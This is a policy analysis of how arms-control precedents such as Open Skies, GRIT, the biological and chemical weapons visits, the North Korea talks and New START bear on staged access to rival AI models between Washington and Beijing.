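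NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. It permitted four kinds of sensor and limited how much detail each could record. The limit was 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but cannot study the tank's finer features. The host country could inspect the visiting aircraft and its equipment before an observation flight, and every member could obtain copies of the images.

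Infrared scanners detect heat, so they can show things that an ordinary photograph misses, such as whether an engine has been running. For this reason, when the treaty entered into force in January 2002, it allowed the visitor to use infrared only if the host agreed. From January 2006, the visitor no longer needed that consent.

This schedule set a known time for a more revealing step, regardless of how members behaved before then. The negotiators fixed the waiting period in 1992, when many of the states that had faced each other in the Cold War wanted to cooperate. The members did not have to decide in 2006 whether earlier flights justified the extra access. The case shows that states can agree in advance to reveal more later, but it provides little evidence that the first flights built the trust needed for the next step.

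Politics also delayed the whole treaty. The talks moved slowly until the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev failed, which weakened Soviet hardliners. By February 1998, according to Bunn and Holloway, the US Senate had approved the treaty but Russia's parliament had not. It entered into force almost ten years after it was signed. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

A fixed date would be riskier for AI, because a new model can have abilities that nobody foresaw when the two sides wrote the schedule, whereas an infrared scanner in 2006 revealed roughly what its designers had expected in 1992. Limits on detail seem more useful. A host could round log-probabilities, for example, so that a visitor sees that a dangerous answer has a chance of about one in 1,000 but doesn't get the exact scores that would help to train a copy. Both sides would need to agree on how much rounding protects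 the host while still letting the visitor make useful measurements.

### Kennedy's offer in 1963

Supporters of GRIT, Osgood's strategy of announced conciliatory moves, claim two great successes. In *Just GRIT and Bear It*, Bidgood (2021) argues that Presidents Kennedy and George H. W. Bush used it to overcome each side's image of the other as an enemy, and recommends it for the United States and Russia today. Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book that someone in Michigan had sent, but this does not show that Kennedy read it. Osgood joined an advisory board of the American arms control agency only in 1964, after Kennedy's death.

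In his *American University Commencement Address* on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for a relaxation of tensions and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet Union paused its tests and accepted a partial ban in principle, which it had long resisted. The two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that summer.

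The speech sounded like GRIT, but Bunn and Holloway point out that the offer depended on Soviet restraint. They call this conditional reciprocity, in which one side says what it will do and what it requires in return. It had also taken the Cuban missile crisis, eight months earlier, to prepare the two countries for such an offer. They had come close to nuclear war and had ended the crisis partly through a secret understanding to remove missiles from both Cuba and Turkey. Bunn and Holloway believe that private talks preceded all the successful conditional moves that followed in the 1960s.

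The treaty also did not require either side to open anything to inspection. It did not ban underground tests because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to monitor them. Kennedy's success is good evidence that an announced offer can lead to an agreement, but it does not show that such offers lead to deeper access.

In further exchanges, both governments froze military budgets, cut planned production of nuclear material, and withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from Germany. This cooperation did not survive Nikita Khrushchev's removal in October 1964 and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, points out that GRIT has no safeguard against a partner who behaves well only until the stakes rise.

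Khrushchev had tried a purer form of the strategy and got much less from it. Between 1953 and 1961, he cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million. Early Soviet gestures helped bring about a summit and a treaty on Austria's independence in 1955, but the Eisenhower administration dismissed the troop cuts as propaganda and economic necessity. Khrushchev made the cuts easier to dismiss by boasting about missiles and promising to bury capitalism. He abandoned the latest cuts in 1961, after Kennedy had responded to pressure on Berlin by calling up reserves and seeking more missiles. A host that opened a model while its officials boasted of overtaking the rival might meet the same suspicion.

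### Gorbachev and Bush

Gorbachev's troop cuts are the most impressive case for unconditional moves. On 7 December 1988, he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever happened in arms control talks. It would also withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. These withdrawals were larger than anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of unsuccessful negotiations.

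The Warsaw Pact then published detailed figures on its forces, which NATO had sought for years. In November 1990, the two alliances signed a treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe and provided inspection rights, which Gorbachev's announcements had not. Bunn and Holloway classify this as GRIT and judge its long-term results more important than those of any other move they studied.

Gorbachev's concessions hurt him politically at home. Soviet generals complained that the West had not done enough in return, especially on naval forces, where it was far ahead. Many who thought Gorbachev had conceded too much supported the attempted coup of August 1991. A leader who opened AI models without asking for anything in return could face similar accusations.

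In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff tried to separate the effect of Gorbachev's initiatives from the effect of his taking office. They scored reported events between the United States and the Soviet Union for each of the 504 months from 1948 to 1989, with friendly acts positive and hostile acts negative. Soviet behaviour towards the United States became more cooperative when Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and stayed that way. No other change of Soviet leader had a lasting effect. Major unilateral initiatives had no measurable effect of their own in the months when they occurred.

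This supports the view that political change produced the steps. It is weaker evidence that the steps achieved nothing, because the outcome in the study was Soviet behaviour, and GRIT is meant to change the other side's behaviour. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their data may also miss quiet bargaining. Their model fitted almost as well when they dated the change to December 1984, before Gorbachev formally held power, so the statistics give only a rough date for it.

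In September 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of its smaller nuclear weapons were in republics that might soon be independent. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove smaller nuclear weapons from its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others. Bush invited Moscow to respond but did not make the withdrawal depend on a response. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced even larger steps, which Bunn and Holloway say were expected to cover more than 10,000 weapons.

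*Following START*, a study of why Bush took this risk, credits the initiatives with the largest reductions in the two arsenals to date. It tests five theories of the decision, none of them GRIT. Both presidents feared that Moscow would lose control of the Soviet weapons, which gave them an urgent common interest whatever they thought of each other. They had also met and negotiated for years. Bush's opening move was also relatively safe, because he could have sent the weapons back if Gorbachev had not responded.

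The two governments gave up openness for this speed. They had agreed on no common standards for carrying out their promises and no monitoring, as the Carnegie Endowment (2000) noted. In 1998, Bunn and Holloway reported that the two countries still had no comprehensive way to verify how many warheads either had dismantled. As in 1963, an announced initiative produced restraint without giving either side a better view of the other. Within a week, two governments could similarly promise to delay releasing dangerous AI models, then spend years unable to check whether either had done so.

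Some analysts doubt that restraint encourages a rival to reciprocate. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) examine American nuclear and missile defence policy since the late 1960s in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They report finding virtually no evidence that other countries matched American restraint. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

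The claim is too sweeping. Gorbachev answered Bush within eight days. President Johnson proposed mutual restraint before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and American satellites then showed that work had stopped at one new site near Moscow. Trachtenberg and colleagues also begin their study after Kennedy's offer. But they have a point about restraint when no response is requested. Between 1966 and 1979, the United States did not increase its number of long-range missiles, while the Soviet Union kept building. Bunn and Holloway do not count this as an attempt at reciprocity, because Washington, as far as they know, never invited a response, and because it was fitting its missiles with more warheads.

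All but one of the successful arms control moves between 1957 and 1972 were offers that specified what the other side should do in return. Specifying this also protected leaders from the charge of giving something for nothing. Such offers are harder to make when the two sides have different things to give up. When the Carter administration wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, it asked for Soviet concessions on other weapons, because the Soviets had no neutron bomb to cancel. The Soviets proposed that both sides renounce neutron bombs, and the administration rejected that as inadequate. A swap of closed AI models would run into the same difficulty as long as most of China's models are open.

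## Where did staged openness stall or collapse?

Five other attempts at openness between rivals stopped at a point that the record lets us identify.

| Case | What the governments did | The step they did not take |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament talks, 1955 | Came close to agreeing on the main terms | Concluding a treaty |
| US-Soviet chemical weapons memorandum, 1989 | Exchanged data and inspected declared sites | Inspecting undeclared sites |
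| American, British and Russian biological visits, 1992 | Visited civilian laboratories and drug companies | Visiting Russian military laboratories |
| India and Pakistan, since 1992 | Exchange lists of nuclear sites every January | Checking the lists |
| Six-Party Talks on North Korea, 2005–08 | Shut down a reactor, delivered fuel and received a declaration | Agreeing how to check the declaration |

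This section covers five cases chosen because they stalled, so they can show what went wrong and whether anyone could have foreseen it, but not how often staged openness fails.

### From civilian laboratories to military ones

The biological visits are the closest parallel to opening an AI model because they involved research with civilian and military uses, private companies, and a host suspected of hiding a weapons programme. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at the supposedly civilian Soviet organisation Biopreparat, defected to Britain and described work on biological weapons that a 1972 convention had banned. Under Western pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit some of Biopreparat's institutes.

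David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits on both sides. Kelly (2002) recalls in *The Trilateral Agreement* that the two sides spent so long negotiating the details that the Soviet hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The visitors saw four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

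In September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russian officials had confirmed that the programme existed, the three governments formalised the visits. In their joint statement, which appears in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia agreed to visits to any non-military site at any time, with unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recordings. Visits to comparable American and British sites would follow. For military sites, the governments agreed only to create a working group. Kelly places Biopreparat at the edge of the weapons programme and believes that the military part remained concealed, so the governments had postponed the more important step.

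Even the civilian step shrank once the parties began to carry it out. In May 1993 they agreed on limits to sampling and recording, and on "managed access", which lets a host shield sensitive things from view. They also argued over what counted as a site. The visitors could choose four sites, some of which shared grounds with other suspicious organisations. The Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site in exchange. Rival states could easily have the same argument about AI. If a visitor may examine four models, the host could say that a version trained further for cyber operations is a fifth.

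The visitors still found signs of weapons work since 1975 at three of the four sites, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. Kelly credits much of this to defectors, who had told them what to look for. One defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat. He had taken part on the Soviet side in the earlier visits and could confirm that the hosts had deceived their guests. Without such a source, visitors examining a rival's AI model would find it much harder to tell an honest explanation from a cover story.

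Russian experts made their return visits in February and March 1994, to two Pfizer sites, a US government animal disease centre, and Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. The industry's hostility contributed to the US decision in July 2001 to reject a draft protocol for verifying the 1972 convention. Evans Medical, which had a team of government advisers, handled the Russian requests comfortably.

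This is a serious warning for AI because private companies own the leading American models. The US government would be offering Anthropic's or OpenAI's secrets in return for evidence that mainly benefits the government. A company that felt badly treated at an early step could lobby against every later one, including agreements with other countries. Evans Medical's experience suggests that good preparation might help, though one company's calm reaction is weak evidence.

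An American official quoted in *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) said that these return visits to American civilian sites depended on "a positive outcome" of the first visits to Russia, but did not say what would count as one. Western observers left an inquiry in St Petersburg in November 1992 deeply frustrated, and later teams found suspicious equipment, but the Russian visits still went ahead. It is unclear whether the United States had waived its condition or thought that Russia had met it.

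The talks then turned to military sites and broke down over the rules for visiting them. The draft rules limited each visit to two days, kept visitors out of parts of a site, and required both sides to agree on the purpose beforehand. At a London meeting in April 1994, the Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their past weapons programmes, and Russia gave none. Russia's presentation in Moscow that autumn fell well short of what the other two countries expected. In 1999 a British minister told Parliament that the working group had met only twice, and still would not name the sites visited, citing commercial confidentiality.

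Western experts never visited a Russian military site, although a Soviet team had visited three American ones in December 1991. The process ended with an unanswered letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996. Kelly mainly blames Russia for refusing to give a full account of its programme, but also says that the subject was crowded out by other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. Kelly worked for one of the visiting governments, and a Russian participant might put more weight on the unanswered letter.

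The two sides had also wanted different things from the start. The United States and Britain were investigating a suspected violation, while Moscow insisted on an equal exchange. Kelly thinks this demand was the first thing to weaken Western confidence, because it let Moscow answer accusations with its own. But it also kept the process going, and may have helped Soviet officials accept foreigners in their laboratories. Washington and Beijing suspect each other, so an equal exchange would suit them better.

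Western governments were not fully open either. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, describes three secret American biodefence projects that the New York Times revealed in September 2001. They included a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet and a mock germ factory. The Defense Department called the work defensive and lawful, but diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left it out of its annual declarations under the convention. Such omissions can make a state look as though it is cheating, even when it has a defensible reason for secrecy.

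### Fewer inspections to keep the schedule alive

The chemical weapons memorandum looked more like a proper schedule. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in Wyoming in September 1989 to help negotiations for a worldwide ban. In the first phase, they would exchange general data about their chemical weapons and visit sites the host had chosen. The US government's draft *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding* lists sarin, VX and other agents by name. In the second phase, they would exchange detailed data and check it through inspections.

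The United States and the Soviet Union finished the first phase of their chemical weapons agreement in February 1991, according to FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996). The detailed data was due in the spring of 1992 but came two years late. In the meantime, the number of inspections meant to check it shrank. The original plan gave each side 15 inspections, five at declared sites and ten "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to places the inspecting side finds suspicious.

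The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) reports that in March 1993 the American government decided to accept ten inspections and drop undeclared sites altogether, hoping to "jump-start" the agreement. GAO (1994), the audit office of the US Congress, found that Russia then objected to the new plan, mainly over the number of inspections. In November the Americans came down to five, and the two countries signed on those terms in January 1994.

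Going from 15 inspections to five sounds like losing two thirds of the value, but for finding hidden weapons the loss was total. Suppose that one side suspects 50 undeclared sites and that five of them really hold weapons. If it could inspect ten of the 50, chosen at random, the chance of missing all five would be

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31.

The chance of finding at least one would therefore be 69 per cent. With five inspections, all at declared sites, the chance is zero. The site numbers are invented, but the second result doesn't depend on them. Two governments that replaced "any model we ask about" with "any model on the host's list" would make the same kind of cut, even if they kept the same number of tests.

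The United States was also reluctant. The Senate committee understood that the March decision also reflected American unease about the reach of the original inspections. Government lawyers had pointed out that the United States could not guarantee foreign inspectors access to private property without a new law. This problem would have arisen under any version of the plan, but nobody seems to have solved it before the two countries signed the memorandum.

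Problems had appeared earlier in the declared data. In 1989 the Soviet Union declared 40,000 tons of chemical agents, and Russia repeated the figure in October 1993. American intelligence estimates and three Russian scientists contradicted it. Russia also failed to mention the binary weapons programme that American officials believed it had. Binary weapons mix two chemicals to make the lethal agent.

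American analysts disagreed about the reason. Some thought Russia meant to keep the ability to wage chemical war whatever it signed. Others saw confusion and infighting, with no single body able to make the bureaucracy produce complete figures. Officials may also have been holding back until they had settled a separate dispute about converting weapons factories to civilian use. More basically, GAO found that Russia lacked the money and technology to destroy its weapons safely. These explanations call for different responses, and inspections of undeclared sites might have helped tell them apart.

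The American government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* page records the schedule's data exchanges and verification experiments as completed. But while they were still under way, the Senate committee had concluded that the remaining inspections were unlikely to contribute much to verification, though they would help both sides prepare for later inspections. Completion is therefore a poor measure of progress, since two governments can finish any step if they are willing to keep making it smaller.

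### Rewards before an agreement on checking

In September 2005, the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas adopted the principle of "action for action" in their negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme. In July 2007, North Korea shut down its main nuclear facilities and received a first shipment of 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. That October it promised to disable the facilities and to declare its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. It missed that deadline, as the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2007* records.

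North Korea delivered its declaration on 26 June 2008. In return, President Bush told Congress that he intended to remove the country from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, Bush said he would do so only if North Korea cooperated in reaching a verification agreement. Arms Control Today's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks* reported that by August American officials were insisting on "a strong verification regime" before the removal.

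North Korea could fairly object that it had never promised a verification protocol. The existing agreements did not require one, as Arms Control Today noted, and Pyongyang regarded verification as part of a third phase. The Americans could reply just as fairly that a declaration nobody can check is worth very little. The negotiators had matched each action with a reward but had not agreed on when verification would begin or what it would involve.

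In its first proposal, in July, the United States sought "full access upon request to any site, facility or location", which North Korea rejected as coercive, Arms Control Today reported. North Korea then stopped disabling its facilities and began to reverse the work. By October the United States had retreated to terms that let inspectors visit all declared sites, but undeclared ones only by "mutual consent", according to the US State Department (2008). The terms also allowed "scientific procedures, including sampling and forensic activities". Based on this agreement, the United States removed North Korea from the terrorism list.

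An American briefing published by the Acronym Institute described the October deal as a joint document and "certain other understandings". Arms Control Today's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* (2008) reported that a North Korean statement on 13 November contradicted the American account of what the two sides had agreed about sampling. In December, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried and failed to get North Korea's agreement to sampling in writing, and the talks ended without a protocol.

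Sampling was a much bigger step than it may sound. When a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, it leaves behind an element called americium. One form of plutonium then slowly decays into new americium, with half of it gone in about 14.3 years. If a sample contains r atoms of this new americium for every remaining atom of that form of plutonium, the time since separation is about

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + r).

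A ratio of 0.1 gives about two years. A smear from a laboratory wall can therefore show when someone made plutonium, and several smears can show whether it happened more often than the host admits. *Verifying a missile accord with North Korea* (Sigal, 2002) describes how North Korea resisted this kind of inquiry in 1993 and 1994. It let inspectors monitor its nuclear site but not work out how much plutonium it had separated before 1991. Anyone planning the 2008 talks could have known that North Korea had stopped at sampling before.

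Samples could also have exposed North Korea's secret uranium enrichment. In December 2007, American technicians found traces of enriched uranium on aluminium tubes that North Korea had handed over to ease suspicions. Washington later gave North Korea the benefit of the doubt, according to the US-Korea Institute's *The Torturous Dilemma* (2010). The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea Nuclear Verification* noted that in 2008 the country was still denying it had ever had a uranium programme. It later disclosed that it was enriching uranium, according to a chronology by NTI, an American non-profit.

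Clearer terms in October would have prevented the quarrel over what each side had promised, but North Korea had two nuclear secrets to protect and would probably have refused them. The negotiations would then have failed earlier, before the United States gave up its leverage over the terrorism list. They might also have failed before North Korea shut down its reactor, so it isn't obvious that Washington would have been better off.

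Governments can also demand access to prevent a deal. Sigal calls verification "a political question in technical guise" and describes American officials in 2002 who wanted inspections so intrusive that North Korea was sure to refuse. More limited requests had sometimes worked. After talks that began in 1998, North Korea let Americans visit a suspicious underground site at Kumchang-ni twice, and they found nothing wrong. North Korea may have agreed because the request covered one named site, whereas the July 2008 proposal covered the whole country.

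### Lists that nobody checks

India and Pakistan have kept up their exchange far longer than any of the others. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and each year to exchange lists of where those sites are. They first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992, and did so for the 35th time on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they fought each other in May 2025.

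Neither country may visit a site on the other's list or demand evidence that the list is complete. The two governments have since agreed on other measures, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests, but none of these allows inspections. This suggests that repeating a modest step, even for years, is not enough to produce a deeper one.

The agreement between India and Pakistan never promised a second step, so it would be unfair to call it a failure. Each country lists the sites that the other has agreed not to bomb, and the lists can serve that purpose without inspections. The agreement probably survives crises because the lists reveal little new, since each side may already know most of the locations from satellites. Unlike the European states that began by giving notice of military exercises, India and Pakistan had no review meetings at which to ask for more.

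Washington and Beijing could copy the exchange between India and Pakistan by swapping lists of major AI data centres every January. That might be worth doing for its own sake, especially if they also promised not to sabotage each other's centres. But they should not expect it to lead to access to models unless they also agree on when to discuss the next step.

### When one side prefers no agreement

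These exchanges all began, but the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed before a treaty was signed, even though the two sides were close to agreement on its main terms by May 1955. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) uses declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not want an agreement at the time.

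This changes the game that the two sides were playing. Strategies such as tit-for-tat are meant for a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would most like to cheat while the other complies, but prefers mutual restraint to none. Evangelista argues that the 1955 talks were a different game, called Deadlock, in which a side prefers no agreement even to one that both would keep. Some invented payoffs show the difference:

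| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats, the other complies | 5 | 5 |
| Both comply | 3 | 1 |
| No agreement | 1 | 3 |
| It complies, the other cheats | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there is always a probability w of another round. In Deadlock, mutual compliance is worth 1/(1 − w) in the long run and no agreement is worth 3/(1 − w), which is larger for every possible w. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the prospect of future cooperation can persuade a selfish state to comply, but in Deadlock it can't, because the state prefers no agreement to mutual compliance. Smaller steps or a more generous opening move would not have helped either.

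Only a change in the payoffs can help, and this usually means a change in who has influence at home. Evangelista criticises tit-for-tat for treating each country as a single actor and so ignoring domestic pressure to keep arming, and also doubts GRIT's assumption that the obstacle is leaders' mistaken beliefs about their opponents. On this view, the Eisenhower administration may have understood Khrushchev's troop cuts well enough but dismissed them as propaganda because it didn't want the treaty that might have followed.

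The same could be true of AI. Officials who believe their country is about to win a decisive lead may oppose even a perfectly honest exchange, and so may companies that expect to lose customers or secrets. They could still join talks because refusing would look bad. A rival that kept offering concessions to such a government would be wasting them.

Outsiders find it hard to detect when a government makes an offer it doesn't want accepted. In June 1955 the American defence secretary sent Eisenhower a memorandum on disarmament. Officials still refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989. A public clue came much sooner, in September 1955, when the American delegate placed a reservation on all of his country's earlier positions after the Soviet side had moved a long way towards Western proposals. When a government backs away from its own terms as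 the other side accepts them, it may never have wanted that agreement.

### What a planner could have seen

Signs of trouble appeared in all four of the negotiations that broke down or shrank, but some came much earlier than others.

| Sign | Where it appeared | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data conflict with independent estimates | Chemical weapons | About three years before the governments dropped undeclared sites |
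| The sensitive step is left to later talks | Biological visits | In the founding text, more than three years before the process died |
| Access shrinks between the promise and the rules | Biological visits | Within eight months |
| A side retreats from its own proposals | Disarmament talks | Within months of near-agreement |
| The two sides describe one deal differently | North Korea | About a month before the talks failed |

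Some of these signs are ambiguous. The rules for a visit are nearly always narrower than the promise, because lawyers and security officers have reviewed it by then. A conflict between declared data and intelligence can mean that the intelligence is wrong, as it was about Kumchang-ni. The most dependable sign is probably a founding text that leaves out the sensitive step, since anyone can see the omission the day the text is signed. Vague terms are often a symptom of trouble as well as a cause, because negotiators tend to be vague about what they can't agree on.

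The causes are also hard to tell apart from outside. A host may refuse a step because it has legitimate secrets, because it is hiding a violation, or because it never wanted the exchange, and the refusal can look the same in each case. Offering a less revealing check can help the visitor tell them apart. Brazil, which wanted to protect its centrifuge design, accepted arrangements that let inspectors measure its uranium without a full view of the machines. A host that is hiding a violation has reason to reject any check that would work, however discreet. One that doesn't want an agreement is likely to keep finding new objections after the visitor has met the old ones. This test is far from perfect, because an honest host may doubt that the check is as discreet as the visitor claims.

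Two of the signs are already relevant to Washington and Beijing. Their separate announcements of the AI dialogue differ slightly, and only the American account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions an understanding on military AI. These differences are small and may only reflect domestic politics, but the North Korean case is a reason to settle them in a joint text before either side gives up anything valuable.

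Armed forces and intelligence agencies may use versions of AI models that the public never sees, and a rival has most reason to fear these. The two governments could also ask now whether an exchange could ever include them, since the equivalent step ended the biological visits. If neither government will say, planners should assume that the exchange will stop at civilian models and judge on that basis whether it is worth starting.

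## What should move a schedule forward, stop it or reverse it?

Once two governments decide an exchange is worth starting, they must agree on what will move it forward, stop it or reverse it. Two nuclear agreements that broke down show how much can depend on those rules. The 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers had a detailed timetable and a way to restore sanctions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had inspections and a standing commission for disputes.

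### Dates, checks and events

*Annex V*, on the website of the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, sets out the Iran deal's timetable. The first step was tied to a date, with the deal taking effect 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed it. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, and neither side can delay it by refusing to cooperate. But a date arrives however the other side has behaved, so a side that is cheating only has to wait. Eight years after the deal took effect, the EU was due to end its remaining nuclear sanctions even if inspectors had not concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

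The main sanctions relief in the Iran nuclear deal depended on a check. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to verify that Iran had carried out a list of measures, which they did on 16 January 2016, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. A check ties progress to conduct, but whoever controls it can stall. Both sides may also scale back a check until they can pass it, as the United States and Russia did with their chemical weapons inspections. Rivals opening AI models would have no equivalent of the IAEA, so each would be judging the other.

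A schedule also needs triggers based on outside events, because the response to a serious incident can't wait for the next date or scheduled check. Governments can argue about which events count, and one that wants to leave can treat almost any quarrel as a reason. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest a narrow definition of an AI incident: a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would cover an agent attacking hospitals but not a visitor quietly copying a model's answers, so a schedule would need a separate definition of a breach.

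A new model should also count as an event in the schedule, and New START shows how to handle one. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the full text of New START, set the moment when each new weapon came under its limits. A missile did so when it first left the factory, and a silo did so when workers first installed and closed its door. Each side also had to exhibit new types to the other. An AI model has no such visible moment, because its developer may use early versions internally for months. The two governments could choose the day when anyone outside the training team first uses the model for real work, but they would depend largely on the host to report it.

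The two governments should use each trigger where its weakness does the least harm. A completed check should open the next step. A date should only end access, which lapses unless both governments renew it. An event should pause the exchange for a fixed period, after which officials must decide whether to resume.

### Why "trust has grown" is not a trigger

MacCarthy and Schonander wanted limits on models to wait until confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. This is a reasonable political judgement, but it can't serve as a rule, because a government that wanted to stop could always say it did not yet trust the other, and nobody could prove otherwise.

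In the preface to the Iran nuclear deal, which appears in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the powers negotiating with Iran expected to gain confidence in its programme gradually, but they did not make any step in the deal depend on that confidence.

Russia set a vague condition for reversal when it suspended New START in 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry said the decision could be reversed if Washington showed "political will" and made honest efforts towards general de-escalation. American officials could not know what would satisfy this. Their own condition was much clearer, as it required Russia to admit inspectors and attend a meeting of the treaty's commission.

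For AI models, two governments could base schedule decisions on conduct that both can observe, such as whether each team delivered its report on time, whether the signed log of questions has gaps, and whether the host explained every difference between the test copy and the public product within ten days. These checks are useful but not very demanding, since a patient cheat could pass all of them.

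A better test would tempt the visitor to hide what it finds. The host could plant several weaknesses of varying difficulty in the copy it submits, and the visitor would have a duty to report any it found. A visitor that wanted to save weaknesses for its own intelligence service would have a reason to stay silent. Missing a hard one would prove nothing, but a skilled team that reported none of the easy ones would have to explain why. The visitor would need to know that such tests may happen, or it could fairly complain of deception.

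### Same access, equal value or the same moment

A duty to reciprocate can require a response that matches the first move in kind or one that is equivalent to it, as Bunn and Holloway note. New START used matching in kind for telemetry, the flight data from missile tests. The United States and Russia exchanged it "on a parity basis", for a number of launches that they had to agree on each year. Equal numbers of launches are easy to check, but one side's launches can reveal more than the other's.

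Equivalent value lets the two sides trade different things. Iran gave up centrifuges and uranium in return for access to trade and banking. This made a deal possible, but there was no common unit for deciding whether the sanctions relief had been worth the nuclear limits. Two governments comparing a week of fine-tuning with 50,000 questions would face the same problem, and the models could go out of use before the governments agreed.

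Simultaneous exchange avoids a dispute over who goes first. Before Iran had finished its work, the American president issued waivers that would take effect on the day inspectors confirmed the work was done. Iran still had to act first, but it didn't then have to wait for Washington to draft the waivers. Access to AI models could be exchanged with less delay between the two sides. Both hosts could load their models, open the sessions together and let the visiting teams alternate in blocks of 1,000 questions. A team that left after its own block would be at most 1,000 questions ahead.

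If A is ahead, B still learns more than A does from the same access. The two could instead choose models with similar scores on a public test, which would probably mean an older model from A. That would make the trade fairer, but B would learn little about the system that worries it most. A could add something else, such as help defending against cyberattacks, but the two sides would have to agree on its value.

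### How New START came apart

New START had a long record of successful checks. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal account, records 328 inspections and 25,449 notifications by February 2023. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

In March 2020, the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all of its sites, citing a clause on temporary exemptions and complaining that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the commission that handled such disputes, four days before it was due to begin, then refused to set a new date.

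On 21 February 2023, a few weeks after the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance with New START, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice if it stated the extraordinary events that justified withdrawal, but Russia's suspension took effect in a week. Washington called it legally invalid. Russia's reasons mostly concerned the war in Ukraine and Western hostility, although it also accused the United States of wrongly removing more than 100 weapons from the count. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

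The United States then reduced its own cooperation to match. According to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States withheld its half-yearly data on 30 March after confirming that Russia would not send any. On 1 June, it stopped reporting the location and status of its missiles, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and announced that it would not provide telemetry. It notified Russia of these measures in advance, called them "proportionate, reversible", and offered to undo them if Russia returned to compliance. It kept to the treaty's limits and continued to warn Russia of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements.

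This response was measured and well designed, but it didn't work. Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* quotes an American official saying in June that Moscow had "refused to change" its course. One likely reason is that Washington was withholding something Russia no longer wanted. Russia had not announced an inspection visit since February 2020, so losing its visas had little effect on it. Matching a rival's withdrawal protects the principle of reciprocity, but it creates pressure only if the rival values what it loses.

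In September 2025, FAS's *The Aftermath* notes, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia then promised to respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. By December, negotiations on a successor had still not begun. The three-way summit in Shenzhen in November produced only a promise to discuss nuclear risks, which the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called "woefully insufficient".

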